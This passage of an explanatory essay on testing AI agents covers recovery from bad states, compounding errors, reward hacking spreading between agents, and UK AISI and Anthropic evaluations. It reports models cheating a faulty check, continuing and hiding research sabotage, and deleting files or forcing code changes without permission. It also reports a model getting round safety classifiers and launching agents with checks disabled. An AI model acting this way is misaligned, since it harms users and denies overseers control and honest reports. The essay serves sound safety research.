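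The test must then compare both the restored system and the outside world with their earlier states. Ending Mythos 5's session would not have removed its package from PyPI. PyPI took the package down within an hour, but by then one of the 15 systems had leaked credentials, and the model had used them to access a security company's database.

A partial reset can also create a new hazard. The research model began searching the internet after its target machine shut down automatically at its 24-hour time limit. The operator therefore has to test what the agent does when part of its environment disappears.

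### What Anthropic's safety evidence could support

AI companies now publish safety arguments that combine many kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the company's models, and separately that the expected harm from misalignment confined to particular contexts is low. The second claim resembles an every-state guarantee, since a model could behave well from nearly every state the testers tried and badly from a few they missed. The report lists this possibility among its limitations, along with the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

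In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

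Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the conclusions did not change while Anthropic was checking the text.

A developer can argue from limited capability that a model cannot reach the catastrophic states, whatever it would choose to do. This can be a good argument, but it stops holding as models improve, and it provides no evidence about what a more capable model would do if it could reach those states. To learn that, Anthropic would need evidence about the policy itself, from states like those in the incidents, and this was the part that Jurkovic and colleagues found inadequate.

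Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. The guarantees in the table are narrower than a claim that a model is safe, but an outsider could check each of them.

| Guarantee | Claim | Test that could refute it | What a pass does not show |
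|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost from the start | Over real starting states, the expected cost is within the limit | Random episodes from the real starting distribution, with their costs averaged | That no single episode or state is far worse than average |
| Failure probability from the start | At most 1% of episodes fail | The same kind of sample, with failures counted | That the agent is safe in states it seldom reaches, or when an assumption about the start is false |
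| Every state in a named set, by testing | From each state in the set, the failure probability is at most 1% | Repeated runs from each state, and an adversarial search for the worst | That the set is complete, or that the model would behave the same outside a test |
| Every state in a named set, by proof | The system never leaves an invariant set, or fails from state $s$ with probability at most $B(s)$ | A real transition, or a measured transition rate, that breaks the proof's conditions | That the model of the system will stay accurate |
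| Recovery | From each state in a stated set, the agent returns to the safe region by a deadline | Runs that begin throughout the set, with late returns counted as failures | That the agent does no harm before it returns, or can return from other states |
| Reset | A reset restores the starting state from each listed kind of damage | Resets from damaged states, including some while the agent is running | That someone will trigger the reset in time, or that it reverses effects outside the system |

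## How language models behave when an episode has already gone wrong

When a language-model agent makes a mistake, the mistake usually stays in its transcript, which is part of its state. If the agent was trained on few such states, its error rate on ordinary work is weak evidence of what it will do next. Researchers had already found this problem in imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert's recorded decisions.

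### Errors that compound

Suppose a learner has studied recordings of an expert doing a task with $T$ steps. In the situations the expert met, the learner makes the wrong choice with probability $\varepsilon$. The expert rarely blundered, so the recordings show little about what to do after a blunder, and in the worst case the learner gets every later step wrong too. The chance that its first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon$, and that mistake can spoil $T-t+1$ steps. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most

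$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}.$$

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that the number of mistakes an imitation learner makes can grow with the square of the task's length. A learner that got back on track at once would make only about $\varepsilon T$ mistakes. With an error rate $\varepsilon$ of 0.1% and a task of $T = 100$ steps, a learner that never recovers from a mistake gets 4.9 steps wrong on average, and one that recovers at once gets 0.1 wrong. Over 200 steps, the averages are 18.8 and 0.2.

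In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The learner attempts the task, the expert labels each state the learner visited with the right action, and the learner trains again on all the labels so far. After several rounds, the training data cover the learner's own states, including those that follow its mistakes. If the learner's error rate on these states is $\varepsilon$, its extra cost is of order $u\varepsilon T$, where $u$ is the most that one mistake can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

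The factor $u$ is small only if mistakes are reversible. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is again of order $\varepsilon T^2$. In the file-maintenance example, recordings of a careful expert would show the expert revoking permissions in Elevated only in the 2% of jobs where the accident happened. DAgger could teach an agent to do this, but it could not help an agent in Queued.

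Language models also start by imitation, learning to predict text that people wrote. In use, however, they continue text that they partly wrote themselves. Later training with reinforcement learning does use their own outputs, but only on the tasks its designers chose.

### Wrong answers in the history

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's past errors make new ones more likely. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach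 that point.

Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one mistake did not automatically make later turns count as wrong. Accuracy still fell as the runs went on. To find out why, they replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

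When the artificial history had no errors, any remaining decline in accuracy came from the length of the conversation, and the largest models, with over 200 billion parameters, showed almost none. When the history contained errors, accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to models being trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which for an error-filled text means more errors.

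The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to get answers right instead of continuing a pattern, or because the system deleted their earlier reasoning after each turn, so they approached each turn afresh. Their reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. Deleting old turns reduced the effect in models that did not reason, but telling them to check their work did not fully remove it.

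### Why reasoning helped in one test and not in another

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Contextual Drag*. They tested 11 reasoning models on eight kinds of problem in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. Each model tried the problems once without help and once after being shown a failed attempt, by itself or another model, and told to check it first. Seeing the failed attempt typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. The table shows results for problems from two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

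| Model | AIME 2024, no attempt shown | AIME 2024, one failed attempt | AIME 2025, no attempt shown | AIME 2025, one failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 51.9% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 54.8% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 94.2% | 90.4% |

The strongest models lost little. Each result comes from only 10 or 13 problems, so GPT-5's six-point drop on the 2025 set is weak evidence. Current models are much stronger than any of these, so the effect may be small for them on problems of this difficulty.

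Both studies tested Qwen3 models, so a difference between models cannot fully explain the disagreement. The difference between tasks probably matters more. In the running-total test, a wrong answer from an earlier turn is just a number, and the model can recompute the total from the dictionary and the list of words. The failed attempts in the second study were full solutions to the same problem the model had to solve, so they gave it a plausible line of reasoning to follow.

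Results from the Game of 24 support this explanation. In this number puzzle, a player must combine four whole numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24, and a solution can be drawn as a tree of operations. Cheng and colleagues measured how close two trees were by counting the changes needed to turn one into the other. When models had read a failed attempt, the trees of their solutions were closer to that attempt's tree than when they had not read it.

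Telling the model that the attempt was wrong did not solve the problem, and the model's own correct judgment that it was wrong generally did not either. After correctly judging an attempt wrong, two Nemotron models recovered much of their accuracy, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal level. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell with each round of revising its own answers, whereas taking the most common of several independent answers raised it.

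The second study is closer to the situation of an agent retrying a failed job, because the agent can still see its earlier approach to the same job. This complicates the case for keeping notes on failed attempts after a rollback, as AgentRewind does. The notes may stop the agent from repeating a mistake exactly, but they may also lead it to make a similar one.

### Cheating spreads between agents

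Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied misconduct rather than failures of competence such as wrong sums and failed proofs. The 17 preregistered experiments involved six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Because of a faulty automated check, an agent could pass without solving the problem. According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #4* (2026), the instructions told agents not to get around the check and allowed them to report the fault.

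| Experiment | What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Same problem | Only legitimate work | 4% |
| Same problem | A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| New problem, empty record | No earlier submissions | 32% |
| New problem, empty record | An accepted cheat on an earlier problem | 70% |

The rates without exposure differ because the experiments had different conditions. In one experiment, the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy.

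Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection against further cheating. When Vaid changed only the label on a cheat from "accepted" to "rejected", most agents still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, and 34% of agents cheated anyway. A visible cheat shows other agents how to cheat and suggests that the team will tolerate it. A "rejected" label should remove the suggestion of tolerance, so these results suggest that showing agents how to cheat has a strong effect on its own. Similarly, in reasoning tasks, models followed failed attempts even when these were correctly labeled.

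The models differed widely. Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty check in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, a planted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 11% to 30% over successive rounds, and warnings from agents that followed the rules slowed the spread. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

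A low rate of cheating among agents that work alone may not hold in a team, because it was measured only from the start of an episode. If each of 256 agents had an independent 1% chance of cheating without any example to copy, there would be a 92% chance that at least one did. The others would then be working from a state that single-agent tests had not covered.

### Continuing another model's sabotage

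The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested what models do when their own history appears to contain deliberate wrongdoing. Its paper *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes simulated jobs in which a model works as a research agent inside an AI company and must finish a whole task without human help. A job may be, for example, to change how a future model behaves. The 297 scenarios vary in the purpose of the research, its method, and whether it threatens the continued operation of the model under test.

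In the first part of the test, the model starts the task from the beginning and has opportunities to sabotage it. Other language models graded the transcripts, and people reviewed them. None of the four Claude models sabotaged the research. The graders flagged a few cases, but the reviewers attributed these to grading errors.

The second part is a continuation test. A separate model writes a realistic trajectory in which an agent has begun to undermine the research. The testers cut this trajectory off at various points and give it to the model under test as its own task history, including the earlier reasoning and actions. They observe whether the model reports and corrects the problem or actively continues the sabotage.

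| Model | Sabotage from an ordinary start | Actively continued sabotage | Hid its reasoning, among cases of continued sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | None | 7% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 4% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 3% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 0% | No cases |

The last column gives the share of cases in which the model reasoned about sabotage but presented its work to the user as harmless. If the 65% applied to all of Mythos Preview's continuations, it would have hidden continued sabotage in about 4.6% of runs, and Opus 4.6 in about 0.15%. So the models differ much more in covert behaviour than the 7% and 3% figures suggest. UK AISI does not know what caused the gap in covert behaviour.

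A test from ordinary starts could not have revealed these differences, because all four models had perfect records there. But a model that rarely continues sabotage does not necessarily recover from it. It can miss the earlier sabotage and finish the job in good faith, which leaves the damage in place. To support a recovery guarantee, testers would need to measure how often the model repairs the research or alerts someone by a set deadline.

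Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives the same rates and adds that an earlier version continued the sabotage in 12% of cases. Anthropic was disappointed by the result but considers it a fairly narrow weakness, since the model had become less likely to do such things spontaneously.

### Resampling before the damage

Unlike the institute's test, which used artificial sabotage, another test in the same system card began from real mistakes. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 for programming, and in some sessions a model had deleted files, stopped running jobs or forced changes to a code repository without permission. Anthropic cut each transcript just before the destructive action, had both models choose the next action, and used a language model to judge whether that action was destructive.

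Every transcript came from a session in which one of the two models had done damage, but each model was destructive in fewer than half of the cases. Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6, both in sessions from its own versions and in those from Opus 4.6, though the gap depended heavily on which model the sessions came from.

Anthropic takes the rates below 50% as a sign that destructive behaviour is abnormal for these models. The rates are easier to interpret after allowing for how the transcripts were chosen. Let $p$ be the probability that a model acts destructively at a given decision. Decisions with a high $p$ are more likely to end in damage and therefore to enter the sample. If the same model makes each decision again, the expected rate of damage is

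$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]}.$$

Suppose that among 1,000 decisions, ten carry a 50% risk and the other 990 carry a 0.1% risk. The model acts destructively in about 0.6% of all decisions, but in 42% of the resampled ones. If all 1,000 decisions carried a 0.6% risk instead, the resampled rate would also be 0.6%. A high resampled rate can therefore occur even when damage is rare overall, and it shows that the risk is concentrated in certain states, which a safety filter can target.

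The method is biased in favour of models that did not supply the transcripts. A new model that was just as destructive, but in different situations, would look safer than the old one because the test would include only situations where the old one had been destructive. Anthropic acknowledges this bias, and using sessions from both models reduces it when comparing the two.

In a separate test, Anthropic placed models partway through a simulated task that was hard to finish without side effects. The models were under time pressure and had nobody to ask. Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 0.3% of cases and gave up too easily in another 0.5%.

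The behaviour persists in later Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions, published in September, describes rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare ones in which it launched other agents with such checks turned off. These made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. In Anthropic's simulations of its cybersecurity incidents, the same model did severe harm in about 30% of runs. The two figures cover different kinds of behaviour, but both accurately describe one model in different sets of states.

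The UK institute could not repeat its continuation test on Mythos 5.1 before release, because Anthropic kept that model out of the UK's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

### Would a model ever be in these states?

One objection to UK AISI's continuation test is that none of the models began to sabotage research on its own, so what they would do halfway through may not matter. UK AISI accepts that models may never meet such contexts in real use and that the evidence is less direct than a test from an ordinary start, but it gives two reasons to run the test anyway.

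There are two reasons to test whether a model will continue sabotage that is already under way. The first is that several models may work on the same research, so one model could inherit a task that another had sabotaged. It should then find and correct the problem. This is a strong reason, since companies already run agents in large teams and Vaid's experiments show that agents readily adopt what their teammates do. The second is that a model willing to continue sabotage may also be more likely to start it in a situation that the test scenarios missed. UK AISI calls this relationship unclear and is still studying it.

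A model may also detect that it did not write its history. Its next output depends on its parameters and the text in front of it, so an exact copy of what it would have written has the same effect whoever supplies it. But text from another model is rarely an exact copy, and if the differences lead the model to treat the transcript as suspicious, the test measures its response to suspicious transcripts.

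Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested how well models recognise inserted text. They found harmless questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as whether it preferred independent or big-budget video games, then inserted text in the model's voice arguing for the opposite choice. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised that the text was not its own in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where it appeared, and never disowned its own text. With more explicit prompting, it recognised up to 95% of inserted reasoning.

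Opus 4.5 also disowned 88% of histories that contained seriously harmful behaviour. This figure is harder to interpret because researchers have few genuine examples of such behaviour by the model for comparison. The model might disown harmful actions even if they were its own. Opus 4.6 similarly denied having written most of its own successful work on programming tasks.

A model can also return to its usual behaviour without identifying the text as foreign. In the preference tests, a difference in writing style made Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise an insertion, while a conflict with its preferences made it more likely to resist one. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring recognition and resistance separately. When the researchers only asked models to continue a conversation, almost none remarked on the inserted text.

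In the continuation test, all four models seldom recognised that their history was inserted, according to *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the institute's full paper by Kirk, Souly and colleagues. Opus 4.7 never continued sabotage, but this is less reassuring than it looks, because it mentioned more often than the other models that it might be in a test when it started tasks from the beginning.

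Models can usually tell a test from real use when asked. Anthropic reports that when testers ran ordinary tasks through the software that generates the continuation test, Mythos Preview distinguished the results from real use with 74% accuracy, and Opus 4.6 with 80%. In the continuation test, Mythos Preview mentioned that it might be in a test in only 2.2% of cases. It continued the sabotage considerably more often than that, so stated suspicions cannot account for most of the continuations, though unstated ones might.

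To make the institute's tests more realistic, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built a close imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. When earlier models tried to tell ordinary tasks in this imitation from real use, the best was right only 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios still looked more like tests, perhaps because models rarely do such high-stakes work in practice. Souly and colleagues point out that if companies did give models this work, the models would suspect a test there too, and the scenarios would then be a fair imitation of real use.

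Recognition is a serious problem if the test is meant to predict how a model would behave after starting sabotage itself, and it could bias the result in either direction. It is much less of a problem if the test is meant to predict how a model would handle work inherited from another agent, because the history would not be the model's own in that case either. The model should still report the sabotage it inherits.

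Resampling a model's own sessions largely avoids the mismatch in style, but it works only for harm the model has already done. Testers who want to study worse behaviour must write the beginning of the episode themselves or have another model write it.

### Training on episodes that begin badly

DAgger trained on the states that follow mistakes. Cheng and colleagues tried a version of this with GPT-OSS-20B, the model harmed most by failed attempts. They trained it on examples in which a model checks an attempt, finds it wrong and solves the problem from scratch. Other examples began with a correct attempt, which the model learned to reuse. The table shows the results on two mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT.

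| Problems | No attempt shown, before training | Failed attempt shown, before training | Failed attempt shown, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 17.5% | 40.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |
| HMMT 2024 | 40.2% | 13.3% | 19.2% |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.6% | 21.2% | 27.8% |

The training recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy on AIME 2024, but only 6% to 22% on the other three sets. It also made the model do worse when the attempt it read was correct, because the model became less likely to build on earlier work.

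Cleaning the transcript is an alternative that needs no training. Cheng and colleagues had models plan a solution without seeing the failed attempt, then use the plan to keep only the attempt's sound and useful steps. On a set of hard science questions, this raised the accuracy of Nemotron-32B from 49% to 68%, slightly above its accuracy when it was shown no attempt. Results for other models and tasks were less consistent. The method also at least doubles the computation and relies on the model's judgement of which steps are sound.

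Both methods help a model to reason as if the failed attempt had never happened. That is appropriate in mathematics, where a failed attempt leaves the problem unchanged. But an agent that has deleted a folder needs to remember the deletion to restore the folder or tell its owner. It has to abandon the approach that caused the damage but keep an accurate record of what it did. A training set for such agents would have to include examples of repairing and disclosing damage, as well as starting afresh, and its designers would have to test the trained agents on kinds of damage the examples did not cover.
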